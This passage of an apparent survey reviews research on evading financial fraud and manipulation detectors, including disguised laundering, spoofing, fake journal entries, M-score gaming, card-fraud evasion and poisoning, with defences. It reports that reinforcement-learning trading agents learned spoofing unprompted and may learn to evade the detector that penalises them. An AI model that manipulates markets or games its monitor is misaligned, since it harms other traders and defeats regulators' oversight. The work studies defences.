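These losses are moderate considering that the detector had no chance to adapt, but the attack was also weak. Clark's changes were random and didn't respond to the detector, and the new accounts had no ordinary activity to disguise them. Clark also made no deliberate changes to timing. The detector had the advantage of seeing the whole network of transactions, which no single bank can.

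### TransXion, a benchmark edited against a monitor

*TransXion* (2026), discussed in the previous section for its laundering-editing agent, mainly presents a public dataset. Chen and colleagues built it because they think existing synthetic datasets make detectors look better than they are. Most of these datasets insert laundering from a short list of fixed templates, so a detector can do well by learning the templates.

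Zola, Muñoz and colleagues (2026) take the template approach in *Synthetic Pattern Generation and Detection of Financial Activities using Graph Autoencoders*. They wrote generators for seven patterns, such as a cycle in which money returns to its starting point, produced 15,000 examples of each, and trained a separate autoencoder on each pattern. With the best design, every autoencoder reconstructed its own pattern with less error than the other six, which shows that a network can tell clean patterns apart. The researchers call this a preliminary step, and they did not test the autoencoders on patterns mixed with honest transactions or on patterns changed by a launderer.

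TransXion has about 3 million transactions among 50,000 people and merchants. Chen and colleagues first simulated honest activity, using a profile of attributes such as typical spending and daily rhythm to determine what each person tends to do. They then placed each laundering scheme, which the agent had edited against a trained detector (the monitor), among the honest transactions. They gave each role in the scheme to an account whose normal activity suited it, kept the order of the payments, and rejected any scheme that didn't fit.

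They trained detectors on the earliest 60% of the transactions and tested them on the latest 20%, so the detectors, unlike Clark's networks, had seen edited laundering during training. The table gives results for two graph neural networks on TransXion and three older synthetic datasets. Average precision, like PR-AUC, depends mostly on how many of the highest-scoring transactions are really laundering.

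| Dataset | Average precision, network 1 (GIN) | Average precision, network 2 (PNA) | ROC area, network 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMLSim | 0.693 | 0.638 | 0.930 |
| AMLWorld | 0.638 | 0.631 | 0.986 |
| SAML-D | 0.992 | 0.989 | 1.000 |
| TransXion | 0.288 | 0.351 | 0.969 |

The ROC column can be misleading when laundering is rare. The network's ROC score was higher on TransXion (0.969) than on AMLSim, but its average precision on TransXion was less than half its AMLSim value. XGBoost, which classified each transaction in isolation, had an even lower average precision on TransXion, at 0.172 compared with 0.921 on AMLSim.

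The edited laundering can't be credited with the whole drop, because the datasets also differ in size, in how common laundering is and in how the honest accounts behave, all of which affect average precision. The experiment in the previous section gives the cleanest evidence, because the researchers applied their agent to an existing dataset (AMLWorld) and changed nothing else. The first network's score fell by about a fifth, much less than the gap between AMLWorld and TransXion. A dataset can also be hard without being realistic. The researchers compared TransXion's network of payments with published descriptions of real payment systems and found similar features, such as a few hubs that deal with many small accounts, but this doesn't test whether the laundering is realistic.

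Adding customer profiles raised the average precision of all four graph networks tested, from 0.288 to 0.317 for one of them. LightGBM, a detector made of decision trees, gained more, at 0.124. This makes sense because a payment that is ordinary for a wholesaler may be strange for a student, and editing the payments doesn't change who the customer is. However, the simulation used the profiles to generate honest behaviour, so they were bound to be informative. Real profiles may be out of date, and a mule's account has the profile of a real and usually unremarkable person.

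### GANs that only supply extra examples of fraud

Most GANs in fraud detection only generate extra examples of known fraud to train a classifier. They never receive a detector's score and aren't trained to evade detection.

Charitou, Dragicevic and d'Avila Garcez (2021), in *Synthetic Data Generation for Fraud Detection using GANs*, trained a GAN to generate synthetic player data for online gambling, which criminals use to spend or launder money. An operator gave them anonymous data on 4,700 players, with 31 features each and labels for those with a high risk of money laundering. The GAN is conditional, meaning both networks also receive the label, so after training the researchers can generate data for high-risk players only.

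They also replaced the generator's usual goal. Let $f(x)$ be the values in a middle layer of the discriminator when it looks at a player $x$. The generator tries to minimise

$$\lVert \mathbb{E}\,f(x)-\mathbb{E}\,f(G(z))\rVert^2$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over real players in the first term and over generated ones in the second. It no longer has to fool the discriminator and only has to match the averages of the features that the discriminator finds useful. This makes training more stable, though many different sets of players can have the same averages.

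Charitou and colleagues report that their method beat older ways of creating extra examples and improved the classification of the gambling data. But the conditions were fairly easy, because about one player in four was high-risk and one transaction in five was fraudulent in the benchmark set of card payments. Real fraud is usually far rarer, which leaves a GAN with fewer examples to learn from when the classifier needs more of them.

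Extra training examples can also target a detector's weaknesses. *One Step Ahead* (van der Werf, 2021) describes a master's project at the Dutch bank bunq that trained a GAN on known fraud and kept only the generated transactions that seemed likely to get past the bank's existing model. The project scored each transaction on how unusual its values were, which features had led the model to miss fraud before, and how much eight of the bank's fraud experts relied on each feature. Unusual values in features the experts relied on lowered the score. The project then added the highest-scoring transactions to the training data for a new model.

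The new model missed about 14% of fraudulent transactions, compared with 21% for a model trained only on real data. False positives rose by 1%. If that means one percentage point, the extra false alarms could outweigh the benefit of catching more fraud. Suppose one transaction in a thousand is fraudulent. Among 100,000 transactions, the new model would catch 7 more frauds and wrongly flag about 1,000 more honest payments, or roughly 143 false alarms for each extra fraud. If about one in 200 were fraudulent, as in van der Werf's training data, there would be about 28 false alarms for each extra fraud. The thesis cites estimates that missing a fraud costs between 82 and 143 times as much as a false alarm, so the new model would easily save money in the second case and at best break even in the first. Van der Werf calculates that the bank would lose about a sixth less money to fraud, and proposes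 two further systems to reduce the false alarms.

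## Spoofed trades and fake journal entries, and the price of looking normal

Disguise usually reduces a criminal's gains. When Pereira's simulated launderer also had to fool a discriminator, the amount it moved fell by more than half. Studies of trading and accounting have measured this loss more directly, because researchers can compare a trader's profit or a company's reported earnings with and without the disguise.

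### How a fake order moves the price

Exchanges keep an order book, a list of orders to buy or sell that are waiting for a match. Spoofing means placing orders one intends to cancel, to mislead other traders and move the price. Suppose Ben owns shares and wants to sell them for more than the current price. He places large buy orders slightly below that price, where they are unlikely to be filled at once. Other traders see strong demand, expect the price to rise and start buying. Ben sells them his shares and cancels his buy orders. US law prohibits this. According to *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022), the US derivatives regulator filed and resolved 16 spoofing cases in 2020, including one with a record settlement of $920 million.

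Traders seem to respond to the order book. Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2023), in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, studied Nasdaq data from April 2023. Immediate sell orders for Apple shares arrived about ten times as often when the best-priced sell offers were more than twice the size of the buy offers as in the opposite case. These orders were smaller on average, so their volume was only about five times as high. The data don't show how much of this difference a fake order could cause.

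Honest traders also cancel many orders. Market makers offer to buy and sell at the same time, earn the difference between the two prices, and constantly replace their offers. Cancelled orders alone are therefore weak evidence of spoofing, and imitating a market maker is an obvious way to hide it.

### A generator that disguises spoofing as market making

Wang and Wellman (2020), in *Market Manipulation*, trained a generator to produce this disguise. They used a simulated market because hardly any real order records are known to be manipulative. The other traders learn from the order book, so fake orders can mislead them. The simulated spoofer buys shares, keeps large buy orders just below the best bid while the price rises, and then sells. In about half of the runs, it does the reverse and pushes the price down.

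The simulator can replay a run with the same traders arriving at the same times, which lets the researchers isolate the effect of the fake orders. For each run, they also simulated a plain trader who followed the same buying and selling strategy without fake orders, and recorded what a market maker would have offered at the same moments. In one example, both traders bought at 99,908. The spoofer sold at 100,102 and the plain trader at 100,044, so spoofing raised the profit from 136 to 194.

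The generator is a sequence-to-sequence model, a design used in machine translation. One network reads the spoofer's orders in sequence and compresses them into a list of numbers, and a second network writes a new sequence of orders from that list. The generator $G_l$ for round $l$ minimises

$$-\sum_i\log\big(1-D_{l-1}(G_l(x_i))\big)+\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_i\lVert G_l(x_i)-x_i\rVert^2$$

where $x_i$ is one of $N$ original spoofing sequences and $D_{l-1}$ is the previous detector's estimate of the probability that a sequence is manipulative. The first term falls as the disguise improves. The second penalises changes to the original orders, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Profit does not appear anywhere in the loss. The method assumes that orders close to the original ones will still move the price.

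As in Pereira's thesis, the two networks trained in alternating rounds. The first detector, $D_0$, learned to separate spoofing from market making, and the researchers then froze it while the first generator learned to evade it. The next detector trained on both the original and the disguised spoofing, a second generator trained against that detector, and so on for three rounds. The GAN's discriminator is also the detector, and the generator trains directly against it, as a white-box attacker would.

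### Three rounds of disguise

The table shows results on 2,048 test sequences. The manipulation effect is the share of the original price movement that the disguised orders still achieved. The last column, calculated from the payoffs, is the gain over the plain trader's payoff of 324.

| Orders | Caught by previous detector | Caught after retraining | Manipulation effect | Payoff | Gain from spoofing |
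|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original spoofing | – | 100% | 1 | 411 | 87 |
| Round 1 | 0.59% | 100% | 0.50 | 362 | 38 |
| Round 2 | 0% | 100% | 0.30 | 310 | −14 |
| Round 3 | 0% | 100% | 0.22 | 303 | −21 |

Each generator got past the previous detector almost every time, and each retrained detector caught everything, so neither side was winning on detection rates alone. But the first disguise cost the spoofer 49 of the 87 it had gained from spoofing, and by the second round the disguise cost more than spoofing gained. The payoffs in rounds 2 and 3 were not significantly different from the plain trader's, so it is safer to conclude that spoofing had stopped being profitable than that it lost money.

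Making the fake orders look normal made them much less effective, because the features that mislead other traders also make the orders conspicuous. The original fake orders were large, close to the best price and all on one side of the market. The generators made them smaller, spread them over more prices and balanced buying with selling, which left little for other traders to react to. Other traders also accepted some of the new orders, so the spoofer made trades it didn't want. By round 3, the manipulation effect had a score of 0.22, close to the 0.15 for the market maker's orders, which weren't meant to manipulate anyone.

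As with Pereira's launderer, the attacker's remaining profit is a better measure of the detector than the detection rate. Bringing that profit down required retraining the detector. The first detector almost never caught the disguised spoofer, which still made significantly more than the plain trader. Retraining was unrealistically easy, because the simulated regulator received the disguised sequences with correct labels. A real regulator would have no labels for manipulation it had missed.

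The experiment may also overstate how much profit a disguise loses, because the generator was never trained to protect its profit. A generator with an aim term like the one in GANfather might have kept more of it. Wang and Wellman say that a cleverer method might lose less of the manipulation effect. They also kept only 10,944 of 30,000 simulated runs, those in which the spoofer had traded early and moved the price by at least ten times the smallest price step, so the payoff of 411 is an average over cases where spoofing worked.

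The biggest limitation is that all the honest sequences came from one market-making strategy with small random variations. A real exchange also has pension funds selling large holdings in pieces, investors reacting to news, and market makers who withdraw their offers when they get nervous. Some of these traders place large one-sided orders and cancel them for legitimate reasons. A detector that didn't flag them would have to tolerate more unusual behaviour, and a spoofer could imitate whichever honest style was cheapest. The simulation can't show how many false alarms a detector would raise in such a market or how much a disguise would cost there.

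### Trading agents that learn to spoof, and agents trained not to

A trading algorithm may also learn to spoof without anyone intending it. Cartea and colleagues modelled an algorithm designed to increase a market maker's wealth without holding too many shares. Spoofing is not one of its listed actions, but placing a large order and then an order on the other side can have the same effect. They found that, for every Nasdaq stock they considered, the best strategy included spoofing over some range of risk tolerance.

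In a simulated market, Byrd trained an agent by reinforcement learning to maximise profit, and it learned to spoof although nothing in its training encouraged spoofing. Byrd then tried two ways of discouraging this with a spoofing detector, which had learned from a hand-written spoofing agent and made 37 errors on about 520,000 test sequences. The first method multiplied the agent's reward for a profitable trade by $1-\Theta$, where $\Theta$ is the detector's score between 0 and 1 for the agent's last 20 order actions. The second made the agent less likely to choose actions that would raise the score.

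| Trader | Average detector score | Average daily profit |
|---|---|---|
| Learning agent that can't cancel orders | 0.000 | $405 |
| Unrestricted learning agent | 0.755 | $61,764 |
| Agent with reduced rewards | 0.072 | $19,987 |
| Agent with suspicious actions made less likely | 0.043 | $21,871 |

Byrd's conclusion that the guided agents made good profits without learning to spoof may be too optimistic. They earned about 50 times as much as the agent that could not spoof, and the traders who relied on the order book, the victims of spoofing, lost nearly 50 times as much as they did alongside that agent. The guided agents may have found a kind of manipulation that the detector did not flag, since reducing an agent's reward when a detector flags its behaviour can also train it to evade the detector. Byrd counts as spoofing only what the detector flags, and acknowledges that the guidance can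 only discourage behaviour that the detector can detect.

Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*, propose putting such detectors inside trading agents, with further versions for firms and regulators, but they did not test this. Their claim that Wang and Wellman's generator eventually had to become an honest market maker goes beyond the results. In round 3 the disguised spoofer still earned 303, compared with 121 for the market maker.

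Some manipulation uses real trades instead of fake orders. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, simulated a market in which price impact grows much more slowly than trade size. An agent that had to end with no shares learned to profit from its own effect on the price. At moderate volatility it beat a method that knew the form of the market model but had to estimate its parameters, while at high volatility no method worked. The experiment had no detector, so it doesn't show how much profit the agent would have lost by disguising its trades.

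### Fixed rules against a learned detector

How much an attacker gives up to look normal also depends on the detector and on how hard the attacker searches for a way around it. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested both factors in a simulated market. Its attacker used random search rather than a GAN. It tried different patterns of orders and kept those that gained the most from moving the price, with a heavy penalty for setting off any of four fixed rules.

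In a market that responded strongly to visible orders, a hand-written spoofing pattern gained 12.06 units per session but triggered the detection rules every time. The search found a pattern that gained 9.78 units, only 19% less, and triggered no alerts in 100 test sessions. With weaker price responses fitted to data on two real stocks, avoiding alerts at first seemed to reduce the gain by about half, but more intensive searches recovered much of the difference. This supports the suspicion that tests with a weak attacker overstate how much gain is lost by avoiding detection.

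Real price movements made disguise harder. Patterns that had set off no alerts on calm simulated prices often set them off when the researchers replayed them on recorded Nasdaq prices. When the researchers searched again using the recorded prices, the number of sessions with alerts in the strongly responsive market fell from 16 of 30 to 4, but the gain also fell by about 70%.

Nandi and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on seven features of each session, such as the share of orders cancelled. It caught all 2,400 test sessions of the patterns that had passed the rules. It also flagged 15 of 100 sessions of a large honest market maker, but none of the 400 sessions of four other honest traders. A search for patterns that would evade the rules, the classifier and a third detector found none that raised no alerts. But the classifier had been trained on the same family of patterns, and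 it relied most on a feature they all shared. The test therefore covered only one style of attacker, a limitation similar to the single style of honest trader in Wang and Wellman's market.

The evasive patterns in this experiment lost money overall, and the gain from the fake orders only made the losses smaller. An honest market maker that left its offers in place for a long time gained more from the price response than the evasive patterns did in the same market. Showing that a trader benefits from the effect of its own orders is therefore not enough to prove manipulation. Nandi and colleagues also asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, to design evasive patterns, and it refused in all 240 rounds.

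Profitability can still help direct a search for spoofing. Fabre and Challet (2025), in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, trained a network on detailed order data from cryptocurrency exchanges. It uses the size of new orders and their distance from the best price to predict how the price will move. Such a prediction can help estimate whether a fake order would have been profitable, which may be harder to hide than the pattern of orders.

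### Fake entries in a company's books

Companies record invoices, payments and other events as journal entries, each with an amount, a date and the accounts it affects. Auditors have to test these entries for errors and fraud. *Anomaly Detection in General Ledger Data* (2026) notes that the usual tests depend on known patterns and the auditors' knowledge, and can produce many false positives.

*Adversarial Learning of Deepfakes in Accounting* (Schreyer, Reimer and colleagues, 2019) considers an employee who has access to the company's accounting system and trains a network on its records. The study used 307,457 lines from one year of a real company's books and 533,009 synthetic lines from PaySim. PaySim simulates mobile-phone payments, so the synthetic lines are not ordinary accounting records.

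The network was an adversarial autoencoder. Its encoder compresses each entry to a point on a two-dimensional map, and its decoder turns a point back into an entry. A discriminator learns to distinguish these points from random points drawn from a distribution that the researchers chose, such as a grid of 25 round clusters. The encoder learns to fool the discriminator, so the entries spread out over the grid. This is a GAN, but its discriminator is applied to points on the map rather than to finished entries. After training, each cluster corresponded to a type of business activity, such as supplier invoices or automatic payments. Moving within a cluster changed details such as the amount, so an employee could choose a point that gave the desired entry.

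Schreyer and colleagues describe two ways to hide a fraud:

- **Replacement** removes a suspicious entry and puts several ordinary-looking ones in its place. In their example, five smaller invoices replace one that exceeds the company's approval limit. This targets rule-based tests.
- **Augmentation** keeps the suspicious entry and adds similar ones, so that it no longer stands out. In their example, 15 extra payments surround a single payment to a rarely used account. This targets statistical tests.

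The paper's abstract says the generated entries mislead audit software, but the researchers did not run any audit software on them. They measured success only by the score from the network's own discriminator. On the synthetic data, the entries it favoured scored 0.49–0.54, and examples from outside the favoured region scored 0.38–0.46. The gap is small, given that a discriminator outputs about 0.5 when it can't tell two kinds of data apart. The score also applies to points on the map, so it doesn't measure whether the resulting entry makes sense. The paper shows that a network can learn what ordinary entries look like, but it doesn't test its claim that an auditor would miss the fakes.

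The paper presents the five invoices in the replacement example as samples from the network, but somebody probably calculated their amounts by hand. The amounts are 5%, 10%, 25%, 20% and 40% of the original invoice, correct to the cent.

Schreyer and colleagues did not estimate what a disguise would cost the fraudster. Each of the 15 extra payments would need a matching payment in the bank's records. Otherwise, an auditor who compared the journal with those records would find 15 discrepancies instead of one suspicious entry. The fraudster could avoid this by actually making the payments, but would need the money to do so.

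### What audit software misses without any disguise

Fraudulent entries may escape detection without any disguise if the software mostly flags other kinds of anomaly. Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Machine learning for journal entry testing*, inserted five kinds of anomaly into the books of four real companies and tested nine detectors that learn without labels. On the largest set of books, with about 280,000 lines, three of the detectors seemed almost perfect, with an average of 98 anomalies among their 100 highest-ranked lines. But at least 95.8 of those were of one kind, entries in an account that the company had never used before. An auditor with time to check 100 lines would have seen almost none of the other kinds.

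Feedback from auditors didn't solve this. On a public set of synthetic books with eight kinds of anomaly, a detector that learned from each review found 68.3 anomalies per 100 reviews, up from 40.0, but the number of kinds it found rose only from 2.7 to 3.0. This is because auditors can only label what the detector flags.

Augmentation is meant to hide entries in rarely used accounts. These detectors find similar entries most easily, so augmentation might work well against them. This is a guess, because Gronewald and colleagues did not test disguised entries.

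### Inflated earnings and a lower fraud score

The best measurement of what companies give up to make manipulated accounts look normal concerns whole financial statements. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Financial Reporting via Maximum Violated Multi-Objective Attack*, studied companies that want to report higher earnings without looking fraudulent. They targeted the M-score, a widely used formula that combines eight ratios from a company's accounts. A score above −1.78 suggests manipulation.

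The researchers worked with accountants and lawyers to limit the attack to changes that occur in real frauds and keep the accounts balanced. They applied it to 979 annual reports from 402 companies with confirmed fraud. The attack follows the gradient of the published formula and uses no GAN. Throughout, it concentrates on whichever goal is further behind, higher earnings or a lower M-score.

The table shows the results when the attack could change any basic item by up to 40%. Change is the difference between the old and new values divided by the average of their absolute values, so tripled earnings count as +100%, and no change can exceed 200%.

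| Goal of the attack | Reports with higher earnings and a lower M-score | Average change in M-score | Average change in earnings per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher earnings only | 8.9% | +93% | +120% |
| Lower M-score only | 1.8% | −41% | −135% |
| Both | 63.8% | −16% | +58% |

To look honest, the companies gave up about half of the increase in earnings on this measure, and probably more in money, because the measure compresses large increases. The attack also failed to achieve both goals in more than a third of the reports. Raff and colleagues consider this a fairly good result for a formula with no protection against attacks, and attribute it to the small number of ratios that an attacker can exploit.

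They don't report how many companies moved from above −1.78 to below it. An average improvement would only move a company from −1.5 to about −1.75, which would still look suspicious. The original reports also came from companies with confirmed fraud, so some of the figures were probably inflated already.

The attack was much less successful against a fraud score it had not targeted. When Raff and colleagues checked the altered reports with a second score, only 34% had higher earnings and better results on both scores, compared with 63% when the attack targeted both. A regulator could therefore make this kind of fraud considerably harder by using several scores and keeping at least one secret.

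## Evading card and online-banking fraud models with little knowledge of them

A thief with a stolen card can't look up the bank's model the way a company trying to lower its M-score can look up the formula. The thief usually learns only whether a payment went through. Most research on fooling classifiers has used images, where the attacker has much more to work with.

### What a card thief can see and change

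Someone attacking an image classifier has the whole image, can change any pixel, and can test many versions before using one. A card thief can choose the amount, the shop and the time of a payment, but the bank also scores it on aggregated features computed from the past transactions of the card and of the shop's terminal. The thief can't change the cardholder's history and seldom knows it. A €400 payment for electronics may be ordinary for one customer and very strange for another, and the thief usually doesn't know which kind of customer owns the card.

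Lunghi and colleagues point out that a thief whose payment is declined may also lose the card. The thief therefore has to balance trying new kinds of payment against repeating a kind that already works, which may stop working after the bank updates its model. A fraudulent payment only has to pass the automatic check, because investigators look at only a few suspicious payments. This makes the attack easier in one respect than altering an image, where people shouldn't notice the change.

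Carminati, Santini and colleagues, in *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (2020), tried three attacks of the kind used on image classifiers, applying them to the aggregated features of frauds. Two of them got more than 98% of the altered frauds past the neural network they were designed for, but only 16% past a random forest trained on the same data. The attacks also needed large changes, and there may be no real payments that would produce the altered features. For example, a record might show three payments today with a total smaller than the latest payment alone.

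A test's result can depend on how it handles such impossible records. In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) attacked a neural network that predicts loan defaults, using full knowledge of it. When they let the attack change anything and then discarded the invalid records, an average of 3.7 successful records remained. When the attack kept its records valid throughout and changed only what a borrower controls, it produced about 2,832. On online card payments, keeping the records valid also led to more successes, but then limiting the attacker to controllable features removed much of the gain. Adversarial training was the strongest defence they tested, while clipping unusually large or small values before scoring was unreliable.

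### FRAUD-RLA and learning from declined payments

Reinforcement learning suits a thief whose only feedback is "accepted" or "declined". *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) describes an earlier proposal by El-Awady, who treated the use of a set of stolen cards as a reinforcement learning problem. The FRAUD-RLA attack divides a payment's features into those the thief controls, such as the amount, those the thief knows but can't change, such as some card details, and those the thief doesn't know, such as the card's history. In each round, the agent sees the known features and chooses values for the controllable ones. Its reward is 1 if the detector accepts the payment and 0 otherwise.

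The agent gradually learns which range of payments tends to pass for a given kind of card, and which values belong together, such as a luxury shop and a large amount. Its successful attempts make money while it is learning.

Lunghi and colleagues tested FRAUD-RLA on simulated card payments, on about 250,000 real European payments from 2013, and on artificial clusters of points. The detector combined either a random forest or a neural network with a rule that rejected extreme values. For comparison, they built imitation attacks that fit a simple statistical distribution to genuine payments and draw new ones from it. These attacks need data that FRAUD-RLA doesn't, although 1,000 genuine payments worked about as well as the full training set.

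The table shows the share of attempts that the detector accepted. In the real data, the thief controls 25% of the features, knows but cannot control another 25%, and does not know the remaining 50%.

| Payments and detector | Outside the thief's control | First 300 attempts | First 4,000 attempts | Best imitation attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, random forest | nothing | 15% | 75% | 86% |
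| Simulated, random forest | card and terminal history | 24% | 28% | 26% |
| Simulated, neural network | nothing | 72% | 89% | 90% |
| Simulated, neural network | card and terminal history | 80% | 97% | 33% |
| Real, random forest | 75% of features | 46% | 64% | 34% |
| Real, neural network | 75% of features | 88% | 96% | 26% |

The second and fourth rows are closest to a real thief's position, and their results are very different. The random forest alone missed 18% of ordinary simulated frauds, so the thief gained little from 4,000 attempts at learning. The neural network missed 19% of ordinary frauds but 97% of FRAUD-RLA's. Results on the artificial data were similar. With three-quarters of the features out of reach, FRAUD-RLA got past the forest 3%, 7% and 61% of the time on an easy, a medium and a hard problem, compared with 96%, 88% and 87% for the neural network. The forest may have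 held up better because each of its trees uses a random part of the features, so many trees rely on features the thief can't reach.

With less control over the payment, the thief also did better against the neural network. This may be because the thief had fewer values to learn and fewer chances to break the rule on extreme values.

The simulated bank blocks the card as well as the payment, so each failure should use up a card. At a success rate of 15%, the first 300 attempts would use up 255 cards. At 80%, they would use up 60, but a thief would have little need to learn how to evade a detector that weak. The experiment also draws a fresh card and terminal history for each attempt, so thousands of frauds never make a shop's recent history look suspicious.

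The real dataset is also limited because its publishers had scrambled the features to protect customers, so the researchers chose at random which ones the thief controlled. Lunghi and colleagues, who tested no defences, say that FRAUD-RLA is no immediate threat to a working system because it doesn't handle categories such as the type of merchant, limits on how often a card can be used, or delayed decisions.

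### A surrogate trained on an old bank dataset

Online banking gives a thief more information, because malware on a customer's computer can reveal past payments. Much of the research here comes from a group in Milan that also developed BankSealer, a detector in use at an Italian bank. BankSealer profiles each customer's habits and ranks new payments by risk. *Security evaluation of a banking fraud analysis system* (Carminati, Polino and colleagues, 2018) first showed that frauds imitating a customer's habits could avoid detection.

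In the 2020 study, Carminati and colleagues attacked BankSealer and five other detectors. The honest payments were real, but the frauds were synthetic, based on advice from banking experts. The black-box attacker had one month of each victim's payments and trained a surrogate on an older dataset from the same bank. The attacker adjusted only the amount and time of each payment and sent it only if the surrogate classified it as legitimate. Each detector flagged the riskiest 1% of payments, roughly as many as the bank's staff could check.

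The table shows the results when the attacker tried to make five payments of €15,000 from each of 320 accounts. The second column comes from a separate test on undisguised frauds.

| Detector | Ordinary frauds caught | Disguised frauds caught | Victims with at least one fraud caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 96% | 38% | 68% |
| XGBoost | 94% | 13% | 26% |
| Active learning (learns from analysts' feedback) | 90% | 16% | 36% |
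| Neural network | 87% | 12% | 22% |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum of features) | 46% | 2% | 5% |
| BankSealer | 12% | 25% | 26% |

The disguise worked well against the first four detectors, and the random forest was again the hardest to evade. BankSealer, a system that a real bank was using, missed three-quarters of the disguised frauds, but it had missed an even larger share of the undisguised ones. The researchers had kept the bank's settings, which mainly treated foreign payments as suspicious, so the experiment doesn't show that disguise weakens BankSealer.

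More knowledge helped the attacker surprisingly little. Learning which features the detector used barely changed the evasion rates. An attacker with full knowledge was never caught but didn't always steal more. Against the random forest in the scenario above, this attacker stole €7.7 million, compared with €8.1 million for the black-box attacker, because the attacker with full knowledge skipped every payment that would have failed. With more frequent, smaller payments, full knowledge increased the amount stolen.

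These sums are probably too high, since they include every missed payment even if the detector caught another one on the same account, which would lead a real bank to freeze it. Carminati and colleagues also consider the attack hard to carry out, because banks guard their data closely and the chance of getting caught is high.

### When missed frauds become training data

*Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023) extended this attack to poisoning, in which frauds the bank misses become examples of honest behaviour when it retrains its detector. The attacker starts with modest sums and raises them as the detector comes to classify them as honest. This time the simulated bank protected a customer after the first fraud it caught, which is more realistic. The experiment covered 30 victims over two months and used data from the same bank, but its six detectors did not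 include BankSealer.

Against an attacker who knew nothing about them, the detectors eventually protected 54% to 91% of the victims. The attacker still stole between €42,000 and €350,000, depending on the detector and on how greedy the attack was.

The researchers' defence is a form of adversarial training that also works for decision trees. They take honest payments, leave the amount and time unchanged, and replace the details a thief can't imitate, such as the recipient and the internet connection. They label the altered payments that fool the current detector as fraud and retrain the detector with them. The table shows the money stolen, in thousands of euros, averaged over three attack strategies.

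| Detector | No knowledge: undefended | No knowledge: defended | Full knowledge: undefended | Full knowledge: defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 187 | 1 | 424 | 102 |
| Random forest | 55 | 4 | 294 | 89 |
| Support vector machine | 291 | 25 | 920 | 247 |
| Logistic regression | 256 | 63 | 673 | 295 |
| Neural network | 267 | 114 | 502 | 326 |
| Active learning | 53 | 49 | 274 | 207 |

The defence almost stopped the attack on XGBoost and the random forest when the attacker had no inside knowledge, and it reduced the losses even when the attacker knew everything, including the defence. Two alternatives did much worse. Removing outliers from the training data brought no consistent benefit, because frauds that imitate the victim aren't outliers. Adversarial training of the kind used for images, which could be tested only on the neural network, let an attacker without inside knowledge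 steal 13% more.

The defence increased false alarms by between 13% and 83%, depending on the detector. Even without it, the detectors flagged 4–9% of honest payments, whereas the 2020 study assumed that a bank could check about 1% of all payments. A bank with that limit would have to raise its cut-off, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the protection would remain.

The defence was also better at stopping the first fraud against a customer than later ones. It is unclear how much the poisoning itself contributed, because the researchers compared weekly with fortnightly retraining but did not include a detector that was never retrained. The attacker would have raised the amounts either way.

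### Adding purchases to a transaction history

Some models process a customer's purchases as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. Fursov, Morozov and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records*, attacked such models using data from three financial institutions. The models predicted a customer's age group, whether the customer would leave, or whether a borrower would default. None was a fraud detector, but fraud models that process sequences could be vulnerable to similar attacks.

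The attacker trained a surrogate on 35% of the data, and the target model learned from the rest. Customers can't rewrite past purchases, so the most realistic attacks only add new ones at the end. When the surrogate and the target were the same type of network, two extra purchases changed the prediction for 88% of customers in one age dataset, 55% in the other and 45% in the dataset on customers leaving. Six extra purchases changed 56% of the predictions about whether customers would default. These figures include predictions that were already wrong. The paper states that about two changes fool a model at least 80% of the time, but its results support this for only one of the four datasets.

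With a different type of surrogate, four added purchases changed fewer predictions on one age dataset (20% instead of 81%) but more on the other (70% instead of 53%). The type of shop mattered much more than the amount spent, so the attack could be cheap.

Adversarial training with about 15,000 altered sequences made one model resist most of the attacks. The exception, which used a language model to replace transactions with plausible ones, still worked, though less well. Fursov and colleagues also trained a separate network to recognise altered sequences. It was right 97–100% of the time when the attacker had added purchases at the end, but only 42–66% for the language model's replacements, where guessing would score 50%. This favours the defender because most customers can only add purchases.

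However, half of the test sequences were altered. If one customer in 1,000 tried this and the network correctly classified 99% of those who did and 99% of those who didn't, only about 9% of its alerts would be correct.

### Who could realistically run these attacks

The attacks in this section differ from the GAN-based attacks in earlier sections mainly in what the attacker must have before starting and what they learn during the attack.

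| Attack | Needed beforehand | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| GANfather | the bank's transactions and a copy of its rules | a graded score for every generated case |
| MalGAN | malware and harmless programs | unlimited decisions from the detector |
| Carminati and colleagues (2020) | an old bank dataset and a month of the victim's payments | none |
| Fursov and colleagues | labelled customer histories from the same institution | none |
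| FRAUD-RLA | nothing | "accepted" or "declined", up to thousands of times |

GANfather's requirements are the least realistic for an outsider. FRAUD-RLA's feedback is the most realistic for a card thief, who sees the fraud model's decisions anyway, but the number of attempts it needs is a serious weakness. A surrogate model uses up far fewer cards or accounts but requires a leaked dataset. A card thief seldom knows the account's history, while a loan applicant or money mule knows their own perfectly.

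A thief with a leaked set of genuine payments could also mount a more elaborate imitation attack by training an ordinary GAN on them. This probably wouldn't help much against a detector like the random forest that Lunghi and colleagues tested on simulated payments. They tried four statistical models of genuine payments, from a uniform distribution to a mixture of ten normals. Without access to the card's and terminal's histories, each model got past the forest only 23–26% of the time.

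## Attacks on graph neural network detectors, and retraining against them

Card thieves had the least success against detectors that relied on a history the thieves couldn't change. A graph neural network (GNN) scores an account partly on the accounts it deals with, and a fraudster has more control over those connections than over that history. A money mule can pay honest customers, and a fraud ring can open new accounts and link them to its old ones.

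### How neighbours change an account's score

A GNN starts with a list of numbers for each account, its features, and updates every list in several rounds. In each round, an account receives its neighbours' current lists, which researchers call messages. The network combines the messages, usually by averaging, and mixes the result with the account's own list. For account $v$ in round $l$, the new list is

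$$h_v^{(l)}=\sigma\Big(h_v^{(l-1)}\oplus \mathrm{AGG}\big\{h_u^{(l-1)}:u\in N(v)\big\}\Big)$$

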